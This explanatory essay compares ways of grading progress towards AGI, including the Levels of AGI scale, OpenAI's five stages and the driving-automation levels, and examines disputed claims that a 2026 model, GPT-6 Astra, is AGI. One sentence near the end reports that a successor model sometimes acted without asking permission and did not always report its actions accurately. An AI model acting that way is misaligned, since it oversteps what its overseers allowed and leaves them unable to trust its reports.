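# Describing the middle and upper levels of AGI by observable behaviour

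## What a capability level is and what its description has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree on the exact threshold, and many now grade progress towards AGI instead of treating it as a single threshold. A capability level is one step on such a graded scale, based on how well a system performs and across how broad a range of work. The level's descriptor describes what a system must do to earn that level. A behavioural descriptor covers only actions and results that an observer can check, and leaves out how the system works inside.

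### Why people grade progress instead of naming a finish line

AGI is only useful as a goal if people agree on what counts as reaching it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI scale, compares nine published accounts of AGI, some of which differ widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. OpenAI's charter reserves the word for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same chatbot can therefore count as AGI under the first account but not under the second.

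A scale can accommodate different definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1 of their five levels, the older formulations of Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan at level 2, and OpenAI's definition at level 4. People can then debate what a system does without first agreeing on what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues cite driving automation as a precedent. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes numbered levels for self-driving cars, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full self-driving), and Morris and colleagues say these levels made it possible to discuss policy and progress clearly.

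The consequences of AI may also arrive at different levels of capability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat machine intelligence as a continuum and suspect that society will go through a series of large changes along it, rather than a single jump when somebody builds a human-level system. Morris and colleagues associate job displacement with their third level and most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, with the fourth and fifth.

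Safety teams already plan by these levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety approach for systems at level 4 and explicitly leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Limiting the plan this way is sensible, provided somebody can recognise a level 4 system.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, argues that grades also make it harder to shift the standard. If there is only one threshold, a sceptic or an enthusiast can reverse the whole verdict by moving it, but moving one of several thresholds leaves the others in place.

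Capability can also be graded with a score instead of steps. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models as a percentage, with the abilities of a well-educated adult as the target. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. These totals show progress very well, but nobody can tell from 57% alone what the model would do if given a job. A written description of a level may provide that information.

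### The Levels of AGI scale

The scale has two axes and dates from 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published the conference version, and the latest revision is from September 2025.

Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches the required performance. Systems are classed as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. In the authors' view, being able to do physical work like cooking or plumbing makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it.

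| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems placed there | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing the work through a computer service, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none |
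| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (the authors call this cell artificial superintelligence, ASI) |

Morris and colleagues first called level 4 "Virtuoso", the name used in older texts. They later renamed it "Exceptional", a term they credit to Shah and colleagues, because they thought it captured the level better. The threshold is the 99th percentile under both names.

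In what follows, "the middle levels" means Competent and Expert, and "the upper levels" means Exceptional and Superhuman.

From level 2 upwards, "skilled adults" means only people who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would measure a system's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a Competent AGI may well be Expert or even Superhuman at a few things.

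For example, in September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. They rated the systems as Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, so the overall placement was level 1, "Emerging AGI". They called these assignments approximate, and the empty cells in the last column reflect the systems of 2023, not those of 2026. The scale is still in use. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as its "Competent" level, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces an adapted version of the thresholds.

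Morris and colleagues describe autonomy separately from both axes, using six levels that range from a human doing everything to an AI acting as a fully autonomous agent. Higher capability makes the higher autonomy levels possible, but the people who deploy a system choose which one to use, and they may sensibly give a very capable system little freedom.

### Terms for reading a placement

A percentile is a rank within a group. A child at the 90th percentile for height on a doctor's growth chart is taller than about 90 in every 100 children of that age. The percentile does not show how many centimetres separate one child from the next.

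The group is the reference population, and the rank means little until you know who is in it. Someone who runs a marathon in four and a half hours ranks above most adults, who could not finish one, but only around the middle of the field on race day. For AI systems, the group might be skilled adults, as in the table above. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

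A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In the theory test for a driving licence, for example, every learner faces the same sort of questions and the same pass mark. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks held out, meaning that testers keep them private, because a system that has seen the answers in training may score well without having the ability being tested.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with whatever its harness lets it do is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, and giving the human participants the same tools.

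A jagged profile is a pattern of very strong and very weak abilities in one system. Most people know somebody like this, say a colleague who does the department's statistics in his head and gets lost on the way back from lunch. AI systems take it further, and in less familiar directions. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, put numbers on it by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5:

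(13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99

That is about two standard deviations above the average, which Morris and colleagues translate as roughly the top 3% of human experts. On a set of visual puzzles, the same model scored 41%. The human average was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model was 1.02 standard deviations below average, or in roughly the bottom 16% of people. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above average on the same two tests. It was less jagged because its weaker ability had improved more than its stronger one.

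Two benchmarks are far too few for a real profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. But the figures do show why they tie a system's AGI level to the floor of its general capability. A reader who saw only the mathematics score would place Gemini 2.5 Pro several levels too high.

### What people need from a descriptor

A description of someone who is good at repairing software can give a percentile, such as "better than 90% of skilled adults", or a behaviour, such as "finds and fixes the fault without being told where it is".

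To check the percentile, you could recruit 200 working programmers, give them and the system the same 40 faulty programs, and see whether the system scores higher than at least 180 of them. The result can be compared across fields, because the 90th percentile is the same rank in translation or tax law as it is in debugging, but it doesn't describe the work. To check the behaviour, you could give the system a program with a planted fault and a customer's complaint that some invoices come out wrong, then watch what it does. If it asks which file to look in, or corrects an invoice but leaves the fault in place, it has not done what the descriptor requires. This test needs no sample of programmers, but it doesn't show how many of them could have done the same.

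A scale can use both. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses the human population as a guide for its six-point scales. Level 1 is a demand that most adults would meet, and level 5 is one that only a small minority would. The paper then attaches concrete descriptions and example tasks to each level, so that a rater has something to compare with. An example task attached to a level is an anchor task.

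Morris and colleagues also use visible behaviour to explain why DALL-E 2, an image generator, counts as Expert among narrow systems and not as Exceptional. They write that its pictures are better than most people could draw, but that it gives hands the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible lettering, which anyone can check by looking at the pictures.

A level descriptor has three jobs, and the most basic is to let a reader tell adjacent levels apart. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026) does this with a classroom scale based on what students say. At level 1 the student says nothing. At level 2 the student gives minimal responses like "uh-huh". At level 3 the student agrees, repeats what others said or asks for a simple clarification. At level 4 the student adds reasoning or asks why. An observer can tell "what did you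 just say?" (level 3) from "why did you pick that letter?" (level 4) without guessing how hard anybody is thinking.

Second, a level's description has to let two observers agree on a rating. Two raters can each find a boundary obvious and still place it differently. Researchers call the closeness of their ratings inter-rater agreement, and small details of wording can affect it. A second version of the classroom criteria adds an example to level 3 in which the whole group had agreed on 6, the student at the keyboard typed 7, and a classmate corrected her. Without that example, one rater might well score the correction higher as a new contribution, while another treats it as a routine fix.

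A descriptor also has to make clear what evidence would refute a placement. For a general system, Morris and colleagues say it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which grades how far AI systems act on their own initiative, has a narrower rule. One part of the scale covers what a system does while nobody has given it a task. Work triggered by a schedule counts as level 2, and work triggered by an event in the environment counts as level 3. A system that produces nothing in the idle-period test can get no higher than level 3 on this part, however sophisticated its work during a task. The scale therefore specifies in advance a result that would refute a claim of level 4.

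The software example needs a rule of the same kind. Suppose a developer claims that a system finds and fixes faults unaided, and an evaluator plants 20 faults and sees it miss 6. Whether this makes the claim false depends on how many misses the descriptor allows. If the descriptor sets no limit, the developer can call 14 out of 20 a pass and the evaluator can call it a failure, and both readings are consistent with the text.

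## What earlier scales leave unsaid about the middle and upper levels

An evaluator needs more than a limit on misses before testing a claim. The Levels of AGI scale defines Expert as "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults". An evaluator has to make at least six decisions before testing a system against that definition, and two careful evaluators could make all six differently without contradicting it.

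### Six questions for a level description

Competent, Expert and Exceptional have the same gaps, so one table covers all of them.

| Question | What Morris and colleagues supply | What an evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | the actual list |
| What share of them? | "most" | the number, and whether any task is compulsory |
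| Which people? | adults who have the relevant skill | how much skill qualifies somebody |
| With what tools? | an open question | what software and AI assistance each side may use |
| How reliably? | no figure | how many attempts to allow, and whether to count the best or the average |
| With how much help? | a separate table on autonomy | who writes the instructions, and how often a person may step in |

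Allowing the people in a comparison to use tools can by itself change a system's level. Morris and colleagues leave open whether to allow tools, including AI-powered ones, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. Comparing it with somebody who drives without any modern safety aids would be a poor test of whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. By the same reasoning, each of the 200 programmers in the earlier example should get an AI coding assistant. That raises the bar for Expert, and the bar rises again whenever the assistants improve, so an unchanged system could drop from Expert to Competent within a year.

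"Levels of AGI" rejects the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs, partly because a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't performing well enough. But the paper doesn't attach a success rate to any level. Suppose a system has to fix 30 of the 40 faulty programs to outperform the programmer ranked 180th from the bottom among the 200. It fixes 26 at the first attempt, and 33 if the tester allows five attempts at each program and keeps the best. It would therefore qualify as an Expert only if the tester allowed the extra attempts.

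Help is the hardest of the six to detect afterwards. If a tester rewords an unclear instruction halfway through, or mentions that the system is looking in the wrong file, the finished repair looks the same as one the system made alone.

### From Competent to Superhuman

Morris and colleagues expect that reaching the Competent level may bring rapid social change, yet they define its performance requirement with a single percentile. Only the percentile changes between Competent, Expert and Exceptional.

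With 200 programmers, a Competent system has to beat 100 of them, an Expert system 180 and an Exceptional system 198. The last two levels differ only in that number, so they don't describe what an Exceptional system can do that an Expert one can't. The 18 programmers between them may be able to trace a fault that runs through two programs at once, or notice that the customer has complained about the wrong thing, or they may only be a little faster. Somebody would have to run the test and watch them work to find out, and the answer for programmers would not apply to translators.

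The wording changes at the top level, where a Superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". The comparison group now includes everyone, but this makes little practical difference because a system that beats all skilled people will normally beat unskilled people too. The tasks change more, as Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might have abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge amounts of data, and communicating with animals.

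These are the only new abilities mentioned in the definitions of the four levels, and they are only possibilities, so a system could lack all of them and still qualify. They also fit badly with a percentile ranking. If no human can talk to whales, a system that correctly interprets a single call and one that can hold a conversation both outperform 100% of humans at the task, so they get the same percentile.

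Even on tasks people can do, outperforming everyone isn't enough for the top level. A calculator is better at long multiplication than anyone, yet "Levels of AGI" puts calculator software at level 0 because it doesn't count as AI.

### The DALL-E 2 rating

The image generator DALL-E 2 is a simpler case than any general system because it does only one kind of task, so the share of tasks it must pass hardly matters. Its Expert rating is based on a comparison with most people, but the definition of that level requires a comparison with skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing.

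A system's percentile can differ greatly depending on whether it is compared with all adults or only with skilled ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 adults draw well enough to count as skilled, and the system's pictures are better than those of the other 900 and of 20 skilled adults. The system is then at the 92nd percentile of all adults but only the 20th percentile of skilled adults, well short of Competent. To earn Expert under the written definition, it would have to beat 90 of the 100 skilled adults.

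The faults that kept DALL-E 2 out of Exceptional make its rating even harder to interpret. An illustrator of average skill reliably draws hands with five fingers, so a judge who cares about anatomy might put DALL-E 2 below Competent, while one who cares about light and texture might be happy with Expert. Morris and colleagues give no rule for how many levels a given fault should lower a rating.

The same system can also get two different levels depending on how well its user writes prompts. In the same passage, Morris and colleagues say that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it too hard to write prompts that bring out its best work. They cite user studies and an online marketplace where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts.

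Elsewhere, the paper offers a principle that supports each reading. One is that a system that demonstrates the required ability should count, even if nobody has released it. The other is that tests should resemble real use. A tester could follow both by inviting ordinary users into a laboratory, but a level description would have to specify this. The paper does say that unambiguous placements will need a standard set of tasks, but the example still shows that an evaluator can't recover the missing decisions from the rating.

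### What the authors list as unfinished

Morris and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their section on testing, they ask which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are required.

They partly answer the question about tasks by saying that a benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning new skills and creativity, and should include open-ended work that may need human judges. But each area can include both easy and very hard tasks. Creativity, for example, could mean writing a limerick or composing an opera.

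The paper gives more than one answer about the share of tasks a system must pass. A Competent system must reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, and a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark has the matching level for practical purposes. The paper also says the required share is expected to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It mentions 90% as an example of a fixed rule, but expresses hesitation about setting one. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a bare majority is 101 and 90% is 180, a difference of 79 tasks.

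The strangest omission is compulsory tasks, because the paper comes close to naming some. It first describes the ability to learn new tasks and the ability to know when to ask a person for help as key prerequisites for generality, but later asks whether such tasks must always be part of the requirement. A system might pass 195 of the 200 tasks and fail the five that test whether it asks for help when it needs it. That system would easily reach the level if those five tasks were optional, but would not reach it at all if they were compulsory.

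### The autonomy table

The paper's most concrete descriptions of behaviour are in a second table, which sorts the ways people and AI systems can work together. Level 0 is a person working without AI. The other levels are as follows.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | An example from Morris and colleagues | General systems likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and hands over dull sub-tasks | checking grammar | none listed |
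| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising a set of documents | Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | both work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | training with a chess program | Competent |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads, while a person guides it or does sub-tasks | advancing scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5: Agent | the AI works with full autonomy | a personal assistant | Exceptional, Superhuman |

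An observer could apply this by watching a piece of work and recording who started it, who chose the next step and who had to step in. The paper adds that a level 5 agent should know when to consult a human, which can also be tested.

Morris and colleagues point out that people choose how much autonomy a system gets, so the second column can't supply the missing behavioural description of each capability level. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every step a diagnostic system takes, the system will look like a tool whether its ability is Competent or Exceptional. An observer could just as easily overrate a weak system whose careless owner lets it act without supervision.

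Even as a rough guide, the table would not separate the upper levels, because Exceptional and Superhuman systems share the last row. The names can also be confusing, since "Expert" is level 3 on the capability scale and level 4 on the autonomy scale. "An Expert-level AI" could therefore refer to how well a system performs or to who is in charge.

### OpenAI's five stages and a three-level scheme

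OpenAI took another approach in July 2024, when it presented five stages to its staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gives the fullest account. Stage 1, where the company placed itself at the time, is AI that can hold a conversation. Stage 2, "Reasoners", covers systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Stage 3, "Agents", covers systems that can act for a user over several days. A stage 4 system can come up with innovations, and a stage 5 system can do the work of an organisation. Bloomberg describes the list as a work in progress that the company might adjust after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

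Each stage here adds a new kind of behaviour, whereas the Levels of AGI scale adds none between Competent and Exceptional. Stage 2 also has a comparison group and a rule about tools, and stage 3 has a duration. But an agent that spent four days booking the wrong flights could still meet that duration. The description doesn't cover what the agent must have achieved by the end, how often it must succeed, or how many times it may come back with questions. The term "an organisation" is also broad enough to include both a village bakery and a national tax office.

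The wording of the stages also varies between reports. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes the shorter text of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. In that version, stage 2 is "human-level problem-solving" and stage 4 is AI that can "aid in invention". A good search engine aids invention, but producing an invention is much harder, so a system could meet this wording of stage 4 and fall far short of the other.

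Axios suggests that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI itself. This seems right for the short wording. The doctorate version is better, though it is odd to ask for basic problem-solving at a doctorate level, since basic problems don't require a doctorate.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI's stages describe different kinds of activity, so a system may not reach them in order, unlike on a percentile scale, where anything that reaches the 99th percentile has passed the 90th. A system might contribute an original idea in chemistry but be very bad at running someone's errands for three days. An evaluator would then have to choose between stage 4, for the best thing it does, and stage 2, for the last stage it completed without a gap.

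It is also unclear which stage counts as AGI. The journalist Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, notes that the term does not appear in the list, and asks whether stage 4, stage 5 or some unannounced stage 6 would qualify. The answer mattered because, as Goldman notes, under OpenAI's rules at the time its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover technology beyond that point.

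Axios also remarks that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's refer to AI acting on its own initiative. This is true of the capability levels in Google's scale, by Morris and colleagues, but they discuss autonomy at length in their other table. OpenAI's agents, which are left to work for several days, also come fairly close to acting on their own initiative.

A scale with fewer levels can leave out the middle. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides progress into Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI, with no level between the first two. A system that works about as well as an ordinary accountant, translator and programmer has to share a level with either much weaker or much stronger systems. "Superhuman" is also the middle of three levels here but the highest of five in the Levels of AGI scale, so a claim that a system is "at the superhuman level" means little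 unless it names the scale.

Feng and colleagues wrote their broad survey for a different purpose and organised it around the parts an AGI would need, such as perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition. For "AGI-level perception", they recommend lines of research, including work on more kinds of input and better resistance to misleading examples. These recommendations are useful to someone building a system, but an evaluator would still need to know which inputs the finished system must handle and how many errors are too many.

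### How the driving levels differ

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which Morris and colleagues cite as their precedent, divides driving into jobs and assigns each one to the person or the system, but it barely addresses how well a car drives. The physical jobs are steering and controlling speed. Another job is watching the road and responding to what happens there. The last is the fallback, which means taking over and getting the car to safety when something fails or when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

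| Driving level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1 | shared | driver | driver | limited |
| 2 | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3 | system | system | a user who stands ready | limited |
| 4 | system | system | system | limited |
| 5 | system | system | system | all roads and conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage |

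Neighbouring levels of driving automation differ by a definite change that anybody can understand without a percentile. Between levels 3 and 4, the change is in whether a person or the system must act as the fallback. In a level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam, the person needn't watch the road but must respond to a prompt to take over. A level 4 car on the motorway may prompt the passenger to take over before the exit, but if the passenger is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe state.

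The standard is less helpful as a model for testing. SAE International states that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". The manufacturer sets the level by how it designs the feature and what it instructs the user to do. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still has the role of driver. So a bystander who watches a car steer perfectly for an hour can't tell whether it is level 2 or level 4, because the two may behave identically until something goes wrong. Even a failure would not settle the question, because a defective level 4 car that handles an emergency badly is still level 4.

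J3016 is therefore closer to the autonomy table than to the capability levels it helped inspire, because J3016 and the table both assign work to people and machines without ranking the quality of that work. A description of capability can use the driving standard's clear boundaries, especially the question of who deals with failure, but it needs a test result, whereas the standard relies on a design decision.

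The names of the driving levels have also been vague. The 2021 text called level 3 "Conditional Driving Automation" and level 4 "High Driving Automation", and few people could guess from those names which level lets the driver nap. A standards reseller now lists a September 2026 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which replaces the names with descriptions. Level 3 becomes automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". According to the listing, the change is meant to make the differences between levels easier to understand, and the new labels are not themselves the definitions. The AGI level names "Expert" and "Exceptional" would also benefit from being replaced with descriptions.

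### Why the descriptions stayed thin

One likely reason earlier scales say little about behaviour at these levels is that there were no such systems to observe. The 2023 table marks every general level from Competent upwards as "not yet achieved". Morris and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it is hard to describe what an Expert general system typically does when nobody has seen one. Narrow systems were a poor substitute. AlphaGo showed what exceptional play at Go looks like, but very little about how an exceptional generalist would handle an ambiguous request from a client.

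"Levels of AGI" supplies no benchmark because the job was judged too complex and was meant to involve people from many organisations and disciplines. It also argues that nobody can list everything a sufficiently general system might do, so the benchmark has to be a living one, with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. This is a good reason to leave the task list open, but a weaker reason to leave the levels without illustrations, because a few sample tasks marked as provisional would not have stopped anybody from adding more. The paper does give examples for every level of autonomy from 1 upwards.

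"Levels of AGI" defines AGI by what a system can do, whatever the process behind it, so a system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to reach any level. This explains why the levels leave out understanding and inner experience, but not why they leave out behaviour. A behavioural description such as "asks the customer which invoices are wrong before changing the program" also assumes nothing about the process behind it. Percentiles have the advantage that the same short phrase applies to every field, but they don't describe the work in any of them.

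The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has published capability scales of its own, finds this kind of definition too abstract and too difficult to measure in practice. Its example is "outperforms 100% of humans". The OECD makes the requirement sound somewhat harsher than it is by adding "across all tasks", where Morris and colleagues wrote of a wide range of tasks. The objection holds for a single task, though. Suppose that 1.5% of all programmers could beat a certain system. The chance that a random sample of 200 would contain none of them is

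0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about one in twenty. A clean sweep of 200 programmers is therefore quite compatible with thousands of better ones elsewhere. Chess escapes the problem because tournaments and ratings have already found the strongest players, and a program need only beat those. Nobody keeps a world ranking of people who write tenancy agreements.

Morris and colleagues say that they aim to clarify what a benchmark should measure, not to propose one. This is a fair defence of the missing task list, since somebody else can add tasks later without changing the levels. It works less well for "100% of humans", because no future benchmark will include everyone. Whoever builds the test will have to replace the phrase with a weaker standard that they can test, such as beating every member of a named panel of leading practitioners.

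## How one system can be called AGI and not AGI on the same evidence

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The same day ARC Prize, the non-profit behind a test on which Astra had just set a record, looked at the same results and wrote of Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

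### Two scores for one model

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with a human baseline, so a system that finishes a game with many wasted actions scores lower than one that finishes it in few.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations through what OpenAI calls compaction.

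| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap between the columns is 45 points at "high" and more than 80 at "low". The effort setting hardly changes the score with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best Standard result.

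OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high as Sol. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. It also reports that a competing model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 99.9%, because the score also depends on the number of actions. But treating Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI raises the question of whether Claude Opus 5 qualifies too.

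OpenAI had argued for its settings five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, use them.

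This is a good argument, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. But ARC Prize has a good reason for its Standard harness, since it can't compare companies' models fairly if each company uses its own software. It uses the two harnesses to answer different questions and will publish both results with labels. It adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Astra falls short by that rule, but scores close to the maximum under OpenAI's. Whether it counts as AGI therefore depends on which tools a system may use, one of the decisions the Levels of AGI scale leaves to the evaluator.

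Press accounts disagree about who can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW reports that it uses documented features open to any developer. OpenAI's July post supports TNW, because it recommends the same settings to anyone building on OpenAI's models. Competitors presumably couldn't use those settings with their own models, which may be what Live Science meant.

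But a rule about harnesses would not have produced agreement on AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often lacks both. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence of efficiency in games like these, but it can't show that Astra could acquire every skill a human can.

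### What people claimed about Astra

Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines. Axios reported it as his personal belief and said he left the decision to users. According to Android Authority, OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reproduces a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggests that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. On that reading, no test result from September 2026 could prove Brockman wrong, because the claim depends on how people will see the model in a few years.

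Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted it. He said he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans OpenAI meant, at what tasks, under what conditions and with what tools. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are the right ones, but without a fixed standard, nobody can show either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't.

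Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes two organisations that looked at the published evidence in more detail and also disagreed. Analysts at the research firm Forrester call Astra an early form of "competent" AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. They concede that the learning lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable, and their category allows for close supervision. The AGI Society considers the evidence insufficient. It separates direct tests of Astra from results of older systems, from estimates, and from abilities that nobody has tested comparably. Forrester's "competent" needn't match level 2 of the Levels of AGI scale, which requires a system to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.

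Much of this disagreement is about how much help a system may have. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates an AI that does well-defined tasks while a person watches from one that people can leave alone, like an employee with the keys to the office. Its columnist thinks Brockman very probably meant the supervised kind. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and didn't always report its actions accurately. Those results would rule out the successor as an AI that people can leave alone, but they hardly affect whether it is useful under supervision.

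The choice of tasks matters just as much. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't contain. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI lists scores of 18.1% for Sol and 41.4% for Astra. Someone applying the charter's definition could therefore report that Astra, the newer model, was worse at work than Sol or much better, depending on the benchmark.

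Critics also questioned how OpenAI handled its numbers. According to TNW's summary, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed. One rate of false statements by Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed from the 98.6% in a draft for journalists, but that may be innocent. ARC Prize lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort. The difference raises the question of whether to count a system's best attempt or a typical one.

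### One claim under six definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones took a more systematic approach in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which introduces a framework called DAF-AGI. The framework rates definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. Each gets a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the outcome
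- whether it requires breadth across different fields, without letting anyone pick the fields after seeing the results
- whether it states what part autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison precisely enough to test
- whether the same rule keeps a comparable meaning over time, with a record of changes

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate governance audit, which gives no marks, records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition false. In the Astra case, an auditor would record that Brockman and Huang both help run companies that could profit from the arrival of AGI. The auditor would also record that ARC Prize writes and revises its own test,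 and that it measured the 99.9% independently of OpenAI.

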